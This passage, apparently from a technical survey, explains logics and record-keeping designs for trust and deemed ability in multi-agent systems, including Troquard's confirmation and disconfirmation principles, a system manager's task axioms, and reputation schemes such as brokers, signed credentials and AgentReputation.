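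*Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022) identifies a defect specific to distributed trust in BT. If the members' tests pick out no states in common, any claim about "all the common states" is trivially true, so the group would trust j to do anything, including something contradictory. The paper's logic, GTL, avoids this by requiring at least one common state.

GTL also introduces degrees of trust. Agent i's degree of trust is the share of the states picked out by i's test in which φ holds. Every state counts equally, however likely it is, so the degree is not a probability. Suppose φ means that a courier delivers a parcel, and i's test picks out one state where the parcel is lost and three where it is delivered: at the door, at the front desk and with a neighbour. The degree of trust is 0.75. If the modeller merged the three delivered states into one, it would be 0.5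 for the same courier.

The graded version of "everyone trusts" also needs care because it pools all the members' states before calculating the share in which φ holds. If φ holds in both of the states that one physician's test picks out, and in neither of two different states for another physician, the pooled degree is 0.5, even though the first physician's degree of trust is 1 and the second's is 0.

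Drawel and colleagues check BT formulas by translating the model and the formula into CTL, an older and simpler temporal logic, and passing the result to an existing model checker, NuSMV. They automate the translation with their own tool and test it on two case studies. For GTL, Bentahar and colleagues translate in two stages. The first links the relevant states into a single path with a marker at the end, which lets the checker count how many of them satisfy φ.

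If the model lists every state, the memory needed to check a GTL formula grows in proportion to the number of states times the logarithm of the formula's length. But designers normally describe each agent separately, and the number of joint states then multiplies with each added agent, as it did for the ten vehicles. Relative to the size of these shorter descriptions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain CTL, so degrees of trust and group trust add little to the worst-case complexity. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports the same complexity class for a logic that combines trust with agents' promises to each other, and tests the method on an industrial case.

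These logics do not assess ability. Bentahar and colleagues say that GTL does not cover whether the trustee can bring about the result, and the values in the agents' lists have to come from another source. Akintunde and colleagues object that assuming trust relations are known in advance is unrealistic. The objection is fair if the aim is to judge a trustee. The logics are better suited to designers who want to know what would follow from a given pattern of trust, such as whether a patient could end up relying on a radiologist whom nobody in the hospital has assessed.

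### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a checker proves properties of the model, and the model may not match the system. The usual reply is that records of past performance also mislead, because past success is weak evidence of ability once the situation has changed.

The vehicle example illustrates both points. When the battery is nearly flat, the vehicle's good record misleads the trustor, but a model with an accurate battery reading gives the right answer. Suppose instead that the battery is full but the weather is so cold that each stage uses two units. The model still implies that the vehicle can deliver in three steps, but the vehicle will stop before the end of the second stage. A record of earlier winter trips would have given the trustor some warning.

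The model also does not help if the modeller got the misleading fact wrong. A designer who relied on the listings in the rare-media repository would model services 2 and 3 as having one copy each. The checter would then produce a valid proof that the pair can deliver two copies, but the order would still fail. This error is also more persistent than an error in a record, because each failed order automatically lowers an estimate, while the checker will give the same answer after ten failures unless someone corrects the model.

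Akintunde and colleagues argue against relying on past performance, citing studies in which people trusted robots too much during emergency evacuations, even after seeing them malfunction. The studies give good reason to check robots before relying on them, but they do not show that past records are misleading. The people in them ignored a bad record, and anyone who had counted the malfunctions would have been more cautious.

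The reply therefore shows that records can fail, but not that models fail less often. Which fails less often depends on what the trustor can observe. A battery level changes quickly and is easy to measure, so a model will usually do better than a record. A supplier's private arrangements are hard to observe, so a record of joint orders may be the only evidence the trustor can get.

A trustor can also keep a record of the checker's verdicts, much as TRAVOS does for reports from other agents. If 17 of the last 20 tasks that the checker approved were successful, the beta model gives an 82% chance that the next approved task will succeed. If the trustee succeeds about as often on unchecked tasks, the check adds nothing. Mistaken rejections are harder to find, because a trustor seldom assigns a task after the checker has found the trustee unable to do it.

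An accurate model is much harder to write for an LLM agent. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that their framework could cover systems in which a neural network handles perception and a conventional program chooses the actions. In an LLM agent, the neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can write down a short rule for what it will do. A modeller can still describe which actions the surrounding software permits and assume that the agent may choose any of them at any time.

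With such a model, a trustor can check whether the other members of a group can finish a task no matter what the LLM agent does. If they can, this would still hold after an unannounced change of language model, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

Checking the LLM agent's own ability is less informative. If an agent may write anything to a program's files, it has a strategy for fixing every bug that has a fix, because some sequence of edits would fix it. Judging whether the agent will find that sequence requires its record or a test. A negative answer is more useful, because an agent without permission to change the files has no strategy for fixing the bug, however many bugs it has fixed elsewhere.

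## A logic that updates ability judgements as evidence arrives

A model checker returns the same result until someone corrects the model. Troquard proposes a logic that works from a log of events and needs no model of what the agents can do. Each judgement about an ability holds until an event overturns it, whereas in ATL a judgement about one situation implies nothing about the same ability an hour earlier or later.

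### Five principles

Let G be an agent or a group and φ a result, such as "the client has two copies". The logic adds three kinds of statement to ordinary propositional logic:

- CAN(G, φ): the system deems G able to bring about φ.
- CONF(G, φ): the present situation confirms that G is able to bring about φ.
- DISC(G, φ): the present situation disconfirms that G is able to bring about φ.

CAN expresses a deemed ability, which is the system's current opinion and may be wrong. The designer decides which events count as confirmations and disconfirmations. They might include a delivery, a registration, a signed contract, a ban or a medical certificate of fitness. Whatever the designer chooses, five principles hold (→ means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or"):

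| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the situation confirms the ability, G counts as able. | CONF(G, φ) → CAN(G, φ) |
| 2 | If the situation disconfirms it, G does not count as able. | DISC(G, φ) → ¬CAN(G, φ) |
| 3 | If G counts as able, it continues to do so unless and until a disconfirmation comes. | CAN(G, φ) → CAN(G, φ) W DISC(G, φ) |
| 4 | If G does not count as able, this continues unless and until a confirmation comes. | ¬CAN(G, φ) → ¬CAN(G, φ) W CONF(G, φ) |
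| 5 | If G counts as able, there is a confirmation now, or there was one earlier and G has counted as able ever since. | CAN(G, φ) → CONF(G, φ) ∨ (CAN(G, φ) S CONF(G, φ)) |

The first two principles imply that an ability cannot be confirmed and disconfirmed at the same moment, since G would then count as both able and not able.

### Until, weak until and since

W stands for "weak until" and S for "since". The timeline below shows how they work for one service and one result, assuming that no events occur after day 8.

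| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | – | CONF | – | – | DISC | – | CONF | – |
| Counts as able? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Plain "until", written A U B, is true on a given day if B occurs on some later day and A holds on every day in between. On day 3, CAN U DISC is true because a disconfirmation comes on day 5 and the service still counts as able on day 4. On day 7, it is false because no later disconfirmation comes.

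"Weak until", A W B, is true if A U B is true or if A holds on every later day. CAN W DISC is therefore true on day 7 as well. With plain "until", principle 3 would imply that every deemed ability is eventually disconfirmed. Troquard's early sketch of the idea in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of “bringing-it-about”* (2014) used plain "until" and so had this defect.

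The formula A S B, read "A since B", is true if B occurred on some earlier day and A has held on every day in between. On day 4, CAN S CONF is true because of the confirmation on day 2. On day 2 it is false because there was no earlier confirmation, so Principle 5 must include a separate case for a confirmation on the current day.

For a log like this one, the five principles amount to the rule that G counts as able exactly when it has had a confirmation and no disconfirmation since. The system needs to store only one yes or no for each group and result. A newcomer gets a "no", like an agent that has failed, whereas the beta model would give the newcomer an estimate of 0.5. A designer who wants newcomers to start out as able can treat registration as a confirmation.

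### What the logic's models contain and what Troquard proves

To give the formulas an exact meaning, Troquard attaches a small model to each moment in time. The model has a set of possible worlds, including the current one. Each world has three lists for every group: the results the group is considered able to bring about, the confirmed results, and the disconfirmed results. Every confirmed result must be on the first list, and no disconfirmed result may be. Three further conditions, which correspond to principles 3 to 5, connect the lists at different moments.

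The logic represents a result as the set of worlds in which it holds, so logically equivalent descriptions of a result always get the same ability judgement. Judgements about different results are independent unless the designer adds rules to connect them. For example, without such a rule, a group judged able to deliver two copies is not automatically judged able to deliver one. Results also cannot refer to time, so the logic cannot express the ability to deliver a book and collect it later.

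A logic is sound if it proves only statements that are true in all its models, and complete if it proves all such statements. Troquard shows that principles 1 and 2 form a sound and complete logic. By a general theorem of Finger and Gabbay, this still holds when "until" and "since" are added to the language. For the full logic with all five principles, Troquard proves soundness but not completeness. A program that reasons from the five principles will therefore never prove anything that is false in one of the models, but it might miss some valid conclusions. This gap doesn't affect who counts as able today, because that is determined by applying the simple rule directly to the log.

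### Actions as evidence

The five principles leave open where confirmations come from. Troquard's first answer uses the logic of "bringing-it-about", which describes an action only by who acted and what resulted. Its central formula is E(G, φ), "G brings it about that φ", and its main rules are:

- Nobody brings about something that is true in any case, such as "it is raining or it is not".
- If G brings about φ, then φ is true.
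- If G brings about φ and also ψ at the same moment, then G brings about both together.

Dag Elgesem added a notion of ability to this logic, and the rule that whoever brings about a result is able to bring it about. Troquard recounts Elgesem's example of Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon probably did not intend that exact distance, and an ability may be exercised only once, but he was undeniably able to jump that far that day. *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2005) shows that Elgesem's axioms are incomplete for their intended meaning and argues that the gap is easy to close.

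However, Elgesem's logic has no notion of time, so it implies nothing about Beamon's ability once he has landed. Troquard solves this by turning the rule into one about evidence, and adds a second rule for failures:

E(G, φ) → CONF(G, φ)
Att(G, φ) ∧ ¬E(G, φ) → DISC(G, φ)

Here ∧ means "and", and Att(G, φ) means that G attempts to bring about φ. So doing something confirms the ability to do it, and trying and failing disconfirms that ability. The second rule follows the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who saw an ability as the power to do something when one tries.

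The second rule requires an attempt, so it can separate inability from unwillingness. A service that refuses an order without trying to fill it keeps its status. But applying the rule requires knowing whether the service tried. In the 2014 sketch, Troquard suggests that a request to the group could replace the group's objective, in which case even a refusal would count against the group's ability.

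The rule also counts an attempt as a failure while it is still in progress. If a parcel takes three days to arrive, the rule records a failure on the first day, when the service is still trying to deliver it. The designer must therefore log an attempt only when it ends, or use Troquard's separate rule for agreed deadlines.

### Simple and general abilities

The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes several kinds of ability. An agent has a simple ability to do whatever it in fact does, even by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result. An agent can have a general practical ability without any opportunity to use it, as a trained tennis player does when miles from the nearest court.

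Troquard describes the logic's deemed ability as a version of simple ability that extends over time, and as similar to general practical ability. Moving from simple ability to general practical ability is problematic. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, observes that once someone has surfed a wave, we have to admit that they were able to. Before the attempt, however, "I can surf that wave" makes the stronger claim that surfing it is within the speaker's control, which a fluke would not show. A trustor always chooses someone for a task before the attempt, so they need the stronger claim to be true.

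Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the inference from success to ability even when the success is a fluke. His main example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. He argues that her chance of being able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1%, the same as her chance of hitting it. If ability required control, her chance of being able to hit it should be zero. But this argument concerns a specific ability, to do something at a particular time and place. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that a single success does not establish a general ability.

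Troquard's confirmation rule is therefore defensible at the moment of success, but principle 3 extends the judgement of ability to later occasions. After one lucky bullseye, Susie counts as able until she next tries and misses. Her next throw will probably correct the mistake, but a trustor may have relied on that throw.

Failures raise the opposite problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a good golfer who misses an easy putt has not lost the ability to make such putts. If a single failure were enough to stop a service from counting as able, one that fills 90% of its orders would lose that status, on average, at the tenth order after gaining it. If clients then ordered only from services that count as able, the service would never have a chance to regain the status.

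An agent can also fail because it lacks the opportunity to succeed, which isn't supposed to remove a general practical ability. In another of Elgesem's examples, a lion in a zoo is able to catch zebras but never gets the chance. If the lion charges at a zebra and hits the fence, Troquard's rule removes that ability. Likewise, if service 2 tries to fill an order while its supplier is closed, the service no longer counts as able, even if its competence hasn't changed.

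With these two rules, an agent's status depends only on its latest attempt. The same is true of the beta model when its forgetting factor is zero, except that it still distinguishes a newcomer from an agent that has failed. Troquard acknowledges that a single success creates a deemed ability and a single failure removes it, and suggests numerical thresholds as a future extension. The main difficulty would then be deciding how much evidence to require.

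The five principles can accommodate thresholds without any change, because they do not specify what counts as a confirmation. For example, a designer could replace the two rules about actions with the beta model's estimate. An estimate of at least 0.70 would count as a confirmation and one below 0.55 as a disconfirmation, and anything in between would leave the status unchanged:

| Successes and failures | ⟨0, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩ | ⟨2, 0⟩ | ⟨2, 1⟩ | ⟨2, 2⟩ | ⟨3, 2⟩ | ⟨6, 2⟩ |
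|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Event | DISC | – | CONF | – | DISC | – | CONF |
| Counts as able? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The agent now needs two successes to gain the status and keeps it after its first failure. After a second failure, it loses the status and needs four more successes to regain it. The gap between the thresholds keeps the judgement from changing after every order. The system must now store counts as well as a yes-or-no judgement, and the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.55 are as arbitrary as any others.

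### Evidence about groups

Most groups have never worked together, so a rule that waits for joint successes would leave them without any status. Troquard's axiom for groups uses separate successes that happen at the same moment:

E(G1, φ) ∧ E(G2, ψ) → CONF(G1 ∪ G2, φ ∧ ψ)

G1 ∪ G2 is the group that contains all the members of both. If one group brings about φ while another brings about ψ, their actions evidently did not interfere with each other. Troquard takes this as confirmation that G1 ∪ G2 can bring about both results, even if neither group knew about the other. The two groups may share members. If the groups are identical and so are the results, the axiom reduces to the rule that success confirms ability.

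Successes at different times do not provide this evidence. Suppose John turns a light on, and an hour later Mary turns it off. John still counts as able to turn it on, but the two of them cannot make the light be on and off at once. Troquard therefore rejects any version of the axiom that combines one group's earlier success with another's present one. The actual axiom avoids this problem because whatever an agent brings about is true at that moment, so John and Mary could not both succeed at the same time.

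Troquard also explains why separate abilities alone should not imply a joint ability. If Ann's ability to turn the lights on and Bill's ability to turn them off implied a joint ability to do both, the logic could never attribute both individual abilities at the same time. Coalition Logic, a relative of ATL, allows separate groups to combine their abilities because an ability there guarantees the result whatever other agents do. Ann and Bill therefore could not have these conflicting abilities at the same time in Coalition Logic.

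The axiom gives the right answer for services 2 and 3 in the repository. Each might deliver a copy on a different day, and each would then count as able on its own. But they can never deliver at the same moment from service 3's single copy, so their ability as a pair is never confirmed. This result depends on how finely the log divides time. If each entry covered a month, service 3 could restock between deliveries, and two deliveries from the same source would look simultaneous.

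As written, the axiom covers only two groups, although Troquard applies it to any number. If three services each fill an order at the same moment, every pair gets a confirmation but the trio does not. Applying the axiom again would require knowing that some pair had brought about its two results as a group, which does not follow from the two services' separate successes. Stating the axiom for any number of groups would fix this. Ten services that each fill an order at the same moment would then provide confirmations for all 1,023 groups they can form, instead of just the ten single services and 45 pairs.

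These confirmations cover only results that split into separate parts. If two services each post a book on the same day, this shows that together they can post two books, but not that they can jointly restore a damaged one.

A designer might also want a larger group to inherit the abilities of the groups within it, which Troquard considers reasonable in some circumstances. The rule can pass on either every *deemed ability* or only *confirmations*. If it passes on every deemed ability, a group that isn't deemed able cannot contain a smaller group that is. After a failed attempt by services 1 and 4 together, service 1 would no longer be deemed able, even though it has succeeded many times alone. If the rule passes on only confirmations, service 1 is still deemed able. Troquard calls the second version more fundamental, and it is also safer.

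### The life cycle of a deemed ability

Troquard puts the principles and axioms together in a six-step cycle. Take services 1 and 2, and let the result be that each delivers one copy of *Robinson Crusoe*:

1. At first the pair does not count as able, and principle 4 preserves this status until a confirmation comes.
2. While service 3 is still trading, service 1 delivers a copy to one customer and, at the same moment, service 2 delivers one to another. The group axiom turns the two successes into a confirmation for the pair.
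3. By principle 1, the pair now counts as able.
4. By principle 3, it continues to count as able. This remains so after service 3 closes, because the closure is not an event about the pair.
5. A client orders two copies. The pair tries to deliver them and fails, which is a disconfirmation.
6. By principle 2, the pair no longer counts as able, and the cycle returns to step 1.

After the closure, the system's judgement is wrong until the order fails, unless someone enters the closure by hand. In step 5, the program that combined the two services must also log the order as a joint attempt, because the services may have no information about each other.

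The log shows which service produced each part, so the system doesn't need to divide blame for the joint failure. Service 1 delivers its copy and receives another confirmation, while Service 2 receives a disconfirmation if it tried to deliver. The individual records are therefore more accurate than they would be if the system saw only the joint failure.

### When the parts succeed but the joint attempt fails

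The group axiom and the rule about failed attempts can conflict. Let G be the group formed by G1 and G2, and suppose that four things are true at the same moment:

- G1 brings about φ.
- G2 brings about ψ.
- G attempts to bring about φ and ψ together.
- G does not, as a group, bring about φ and ψ together.

The first two produce a confirmation that G is able to bring about both, and the last two produce a disconfirmation of the same ability. Since these exclude each other, the logic rules the combination out. It therefore implies:

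E(G1, φ) ∧ E(G2, ψ) ∧ Att(G, φ ∧ ψ) → E(G, φ ∧ ψ)

In words, if a group attempts a result and its parts succeed separately, the group has brought about the whole result. Troquard's 2014 paper suggests almost the same principle as an optional addition, with "has the objective" in place of "attempts". In the later logic, the principle follows from the two axioms.

This is harmless for many trustors, because φ and ψ are both true in the excluded case. The client has both copies, and only the credit is in question. Suppose two translators start translating a book together, quarrel, and finish their halves separately. The logic has to credit the pair with the whole translation. This is sensible evidence that they can do another job that splits in the same way. A job that needs close cooperation is a different result, so the confirmation does not carry over to it.

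It matters more when credit determines payment or responsibility. The 2014 paper uses two Led Zeppelin songs to argue that separate achievements can't simply be combined into a joint one. If Page and Plant write "Immigrant Song", and Page, Plant and Jones write "Black Dog", it would be wrong to say that the three wrote both, because Jones contributed nothing to the first. But if all three had set out to write both songs, the later logic would give them joint credit for both, because Jones's intention to help would make up for contributing nothing to "Immigrant Song".

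The implied principle also limits which other rules a designer can add to the logic. The 2014 paper discusses a rule called strict joint agency, under which a group does not bring about a result if a smaller group within it does. Suppose two guards each set off the same alarm. Under this rule, they did not set it off as a pair, although their separate successes confirm that the pair is able to. If they had also been trying to set it off together, the contradiction would return, so the logic would imply that they cannot have been trying together, which is plainly false of some guards.

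A log can contain a contradiction when each entry covers a long period. If a joint attempt fails in the morning and the members succeed separately in the afternoon, a daily log will contain all four statements. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning from that log could prove that any group is able to do anything. Shorter time steps make such contradictions less likely.

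A safer repair is to count an attempt as failed only if the result does not come about at all:

Att(G, φ) ∧ ¬φ → DISC(G, φ)

The conflict then disappears, because when both parts succeed, the whole result is true and there is no disconfirmation. However, a group that fails can avoid disconfirmation when someone else does its work. If service 2 fails to deliver but the client gets the book from a friend that day, service 2 still counts as able to get a copy to the client. To catch such cases, the designer can define the result more narrowly, as "the client has a copy from service 2".

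## The system manager who records trust judgements

The log described so far contains only what agents do inside the system, so it omits events such as the closure of service 3 in the rare-media repository. Troquard therefore adds a system manager (m in the formulas), who can enter information from outside. The manager may be a person, a management team or a program. This addition reflects practice, since managers can override the written rules in some way in nearly every system that involves people.

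### Entering and withdrawing an ability

The manager changes the record by bringing something about, just as a service does when it delivers a book. E(m, CAN(G, φ)) means that the manager makes it the case that G counts as able to bring about φ. Two axioms treat such entries as evidence:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | If the manager makes G count as able, this confirms the ability. | E(m, CAN(G, φ)) → CONF(G, φ) |
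| t2 | If the manager makes G not count as able, this disconfirms the ability. | E(m, ¬CAN(G, φ)) → DISC(G, φ) |

By the principles of deemed ability, a group can start to count as able only with a confirmation and can stop only with a disconfirmation. The two axioms let the manager's decision serve as the confirmation or disconfirmation, so the group doesn't have to deliver or fail first. For example, a record shop, service 4, tells the manager that it has received a few original copies of *The Freewheelin' Bob Dylan*. The manager approves the listing, and the shop counts as able to sell the album before it has sold a copy.

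However, the manager cannot overrule an event that happens at the same moment. If success confirms ability, a simultaneous delivery and withdrawal would confirm and disconfirm the same ability, which the logic excludes. In a log with one entry per day, if a service delivered a book in the morning, the manager could not suspend it until the next day.

### Tasks, agreements and deadlines

The manager also agrees tasks with agents. TASK(G, φ, ψ) means that G has the task of bringing about φ before ψ holds, where ψ marks the deadline, such as "it is 8 May or later". AGREE(G, φ, ψ) means that the manager and G settle on that task at this moment. The other five axioms are as follows, with TASK and AGREE short for the full expressions:

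| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| t3 | G no longer has the task once the deadline arrives or G completes it. | ψ ∨ E(G, φ) → ¬TASK |
| t4 | To agree on a task is for the manager and G to create it together. | AGREE ↔ E({m} ∪ G, TASK) |
| t5 | If G has a task, they agree on it now, or they agreed on it earlier and G has had it ever since. | TASK → AGREE ∨ (TASK S AGREE) |
| t6 | If G has a task, it keeps the task unless and until the deadline arrives or G completes it. | TASK → TASK W (ψ ∨ E(G, φ)) |
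| t7 | If G has had the task ever since an agreement, and the deadline arrives without G bringing about φ, this disconfirms G's ability. | (TASK S AGREE) → (ψ ∧ ¬E(G, φ) → DISC(G, φ)) |

Under axiom t4, neither the manager nor a service can assign the service a task without the other's agreement. Whatever agents bring about is true, so the task exists as soon as the two agree. By t3, they therefore cannot agree on a deadline that has already arrived.

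Axiom t7 is indirect because, by t3, G no longer has the task when the deadline arrives, so a simpler rule about tasks still open at the deadline would never apply. The "since" formula covers only the moments between the agreement and the deadline, excluding the deadline itself. For the same reason, G gets one disconfirmation for a missed deadline instead of a new one every day afterwards.

Unlike the rule about failed attempts, t7 can be applied without knowing whether G tried. It requires only an agreement and a way to tell the time. But a service that agreed to a task and then chose not to do it gets the same judgement as one that could not do it.

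### The repository, day by day

Troquard applies these axioms to service 2, which tells the manager that it has changed its business model and can now supply the book itself. Let φ be "the client has a copy of *Robinson Crusoe* from service 2". With some invented dates, the record develops like this:

| Day | What happens | Has the task? | Counts as able? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | no | no | No confirmation yet |
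| 2 | The manager accepts service 2's claim | no | yes | t1 |
| 3 | Nothing | no | yes | Abilities persist |
| 4 | The manager and service 2 agree on delivery before day 8 | yes | yes | t4 |
| 5–7 | Nothing | yes | yes | t6 |
| 8 | The deadline arrives with no delivery | no | no | t3 and t7 |
| 9 | Nothing | no | no | Inabilities persist |

The manager makes two entries, on days 2 and 4. The system works out the rest from these entries, the calendar and the absence of a delivery. No axiom requires the manager to check a claim before accepting it, so if service 2 made a false claim, its status was wrong for six days.

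If service 2 instead delivers on day 6, the task ends that day, so service 2 has not had it continuously up to day 8 and t7 does not apply. Delivery on day 8 also prevents the disconfirmation. If the book arrives on day 10, service 2 loses its status on day 8 and regains it two days later, provided the designer has kept the rule that success confirms ability. It then has the same status as a punctual service, so a designer who cares about punctuality could record "delivered within four days of the agreement" as a separate result.

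The axioms don't provide for cancelling a task. If the client changes its mind on day 5 and the manager tells service 2 to stop, the task still continues until day 8 under t6. Axiom t7 then disconfirms the service's ability, even though the service did as the manager asked. Adding "or the client cancels" to the deadline would make this worse, because the cancellation itself would count as a missed deadline. Adding cancellation to t3 and t6 as a third way for a task to end fixes the problem. A cancelled task then doesn't continue up to the deadline, so t7 doesn't disconfirm the service's ability.

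### Ninety-nine successes and one missed deadline

A service that completes 99 tasks on time and then misses one deadline no longer counts as able, although the beta model estimates a 0.98 chance (100/102) that it will complete the next task. A service that misses 99 deadlines and then completes one task on time counts as able, with an estimated chance of 0.02. A manager who considered only whether a service counts as able would give the next task to the second service.

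The numerical thresholds that Troquard suggests would soften this, but Troquard doubts that any one threshold would suit every application. If a service loses its status only when the beta estimate falls below 0.55, then after 99 successes it would have to miss 81 deadlines in a row to lose it, or six with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Six missed deadlines may be reasonable for second-hand books but are far too many for medicines, so the same threshold would not suit both.

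The manager can also correct a harsh judgement manually by re-entering the ability the next day. This works in a small repository, but if a repository handles a thousand orders a day and services complete 98% of their tasks on time, the manager will have about twenty cases a day to decide.

### When service 3 closes

When the manager learns that service 3 has stopped trading, under Troquard's procedure she withdraws every current ability of every group that contains service 3, since the group might have needed that service. This can take many entries. If ten services have earned confirmations for all 1,023 groups they can form, 512 of those groups contain service 3, and each may have several abilities.

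The procedure also misses the pair that failed in the original story. Services 1 and 2 cannot deliver two copies while service 3 is closed, but the procedure still counts them as able because service 3 is not in the pair. To correct this, the manager has to know that service 2 buys its books from service 3.

A further problem arises if the designer has adopted the optional axiom that adding members never removes an ability:

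CAN(G, φ) → CAN(G′, φ), whenever G′ contains all the members of G

As with a failed joint attempt, when a group loses an ability, every smaller group within it loses that ability too. Suppose service 1 has its own copy of the book. When the manager withdraws the ability to deliver it from services 1 and 3 as a pair, service 1 also loses that ability in the record, although it is open and has the book. Under the axiom, every ability of an agent or group also belongs to a larger group that includes service 3, so the closure of service 3 erases the entire record. A repository that follows this procedure therefore cannot adopt the axiom.

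In the milder version, where a larger group inherits only confirmations, service 1 keeps its status. Its next delivery makes the pair count as able again, which is harmless because service 1 can deliver the book without help. The manager only has to avoid withdrawing the judgement that the pair is able at the same moment that service 1 makes a delivery, since the pair would then receive both a confirmation and a disconfirmation.

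It would be simpler to record the closure as a fact about service 3 and have the system check it before agreeing any task. Service 3 has lost its opportunity to trade but may be as competent as before. When it reopens, the manager would change one entry instead of restoring each withdrawn ability separately, as t2 requires.

### Correcting a mistaken or partial manager

In this logic, the manager's entry counts as evidence by definition, and no axiom requires a reason for it. A manager can approve itself, because t1 applies to every group, including the group containing only the manager.

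Later events correct wrongful approvals much better than wrongful bans. If the manager approves an incompetent service, clients place orders, the service misses a deadline, and t7 removes its status. If the manager bans a competent service, it gets no more tasks in the system and so cannot prove itself there. It might still deliver to someone else and earn a confirmation, but a hostile manager could then ban it again.

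The log distinguishes the manager's entries from deliveries, so an auditor could treat the manager as another reporter and track its accuracy. If 45 of 50 approved services completed their first task on time, the beta model would give the next approved service a 0.88 chance of doing so. Favouritism would be visible if approved services with ties to the manager succeeded less often than the others. Bans produce no such data unless somebody still gives some banned services small tasks.

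### Five alternatives to a single manager

Other designs divide the manager's work among several parties. In *Instrumenting Multi-agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes*, Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier (2009) use reputation artifacts, software tools that publish evaluations of an organisation's members. In *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, Teacy (2005) gives each organisation a reputation broker that pools its members' experiences.

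Three newer designs are meant for LLM agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose ledgers and signed credentials. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a framework, *AgentReputation*. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted *ERC-8004*, a standard for registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite.

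| Record | Who may write | Who may read | What counts as evidence | How to challenge an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troquard | The manager, and the system when a deadline passes | The manager, when giving out tasks | The manager's word, deliveries and missed deadlines | No procedure, but later evidence can override it |
| Hübner and colleagues | The organisation's software | Members | Commitments, completed goals and broken rules | Each member can form its own opinion |
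| Teacy | Agents that belong to the broker's organisation | Agents looking for information | Numbers of successes and failures | A reader can discount an inaccurate broker |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Clients and third parties that verify the work | Anyone choosing an agent | Verified outcomes | Post a bond and go to a panel |
| Chishti and colleagues | Verifiers | A program that allocates tasks and access | Outcomes, graded by how strict the check was | The record of the outcome can note disputes and reversals |
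| ERC-8004 in use | Anyone but the agent's owner and operators | Anyone | A number with two labels; proof is optional | The reviewer can revoke it, and anyone can reply |

### Artifacts and brokers

Hübner and colleagues separate observation and punishment, which Troquard's manager combines in one entry. In their example, an editor and up to five writers produce a paper together. Each agent commits to a set of goals, such as writing a section or compiling the references. The software tracks who has committed to what and which goals they have reached. It can block some violations, such as an attempt to take on two incompatible roles, but it can only detect and publish others, such as a writer's neglect of a section. Members then draw their own conclusions, and separate agents decide on any sanctions. Agents also get credit in the published evaluation for initiative and for contributing to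 the success of joint tasks.

An agent that has committed to a goal has to pursue it only once the goal is possible, so nobody is at fault for not writing the conclusion before the other sections exist. A similar condition would improve t7, because a missed deadline would then count against a service only if the service had the opportunity to deliver. However, someone would have to list the preconditions. The important one for service 2 is that service 3 is open, and service 2 may prefer to keep its supplier secret.

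Teacy's brokers add up results and make no judgements. Each agent counts its successes and failures with every trustee and periodically sends its broker the counts since its last report, so the broker never counts an outcome twice. Department brokers can report to a company-wide broker. An outside client can then get all the company's results in one message, but it can judge only the accuracy of the company as a whole. If it asks individual members instead, it can learn which of them are reliable.

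The client should not ask both a broker and an agent that reports to that broker, because it would count the agent's experience twice. The update procedure has no message for withdrawing an outcome, so an agent that reports a failure by mistake has no standard way to correct the total.

### Credentials, bonds and graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central registry can serve a web-scale market, because a central coordinator is a single point of failure and can supervise only a limited number of agents. In the simplest of their alternatives, a ledger stores every task's outcome, cost and punctuality, and the client's rating of its quality. Nobody can alter these records afterwards, but an agent can still improve its history by accepting only easy tasks.

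Signed credentials are more specific. After checking the work, the client signs a statement of which agent completed which task, when, and to what specification. The agent collects these statements in a portfolio, where a new client can look for relevant ones from issuers it respects. An agent that subcontracts must also pass on its subcontractor's signed record. If service 2 had done this on earlier orders, its clients would have known that the books came from service 3.

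The agent deposits a bond before it starts, and the work counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents, which someone has to choose, decides what happens to the deposits. An error discovered after the period ends still lowers the agent's reputation. The matching bond makes it expensive to file false complaints against a competitor, which the framework lists as a threat, but it will also put off some honest clients with small claims.

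The framework replaces a single yes-or-no status with graduated authority. An agent with little trust works under spending limits and compulsory supervision, and gains freedom as its reputation improves. Reputation is public, but each client sets its own threshold, so an agent can qualify for a routine task but not a dangerous one on the same record. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its access permissions, including those it has passed on to other agents. This limits the damage from a compromised agent, but it also gives a competitor more to gain from a false complaint. The framework's suggested safeguard against overreaction is to damp changes in reputation.

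All of this is a proposal without experiments. A ledger also preserves entries whether or not they are true. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that a blockchain cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning is correct or its retrieved information is true.

### AgentReputation: grading the checks

Chishti and colleagues address a different weakness, that two successes may have been checked in very different ways. Their record of each outcome includes how it was verified and how strong that method is. Automatic code analysis ranks lowest, running tests ranks higher, and review by experts who try to break the work ranks highest. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task. A program called the policy engine uses the cards to rank agents and to set their access rights and the collateral they must deposit.

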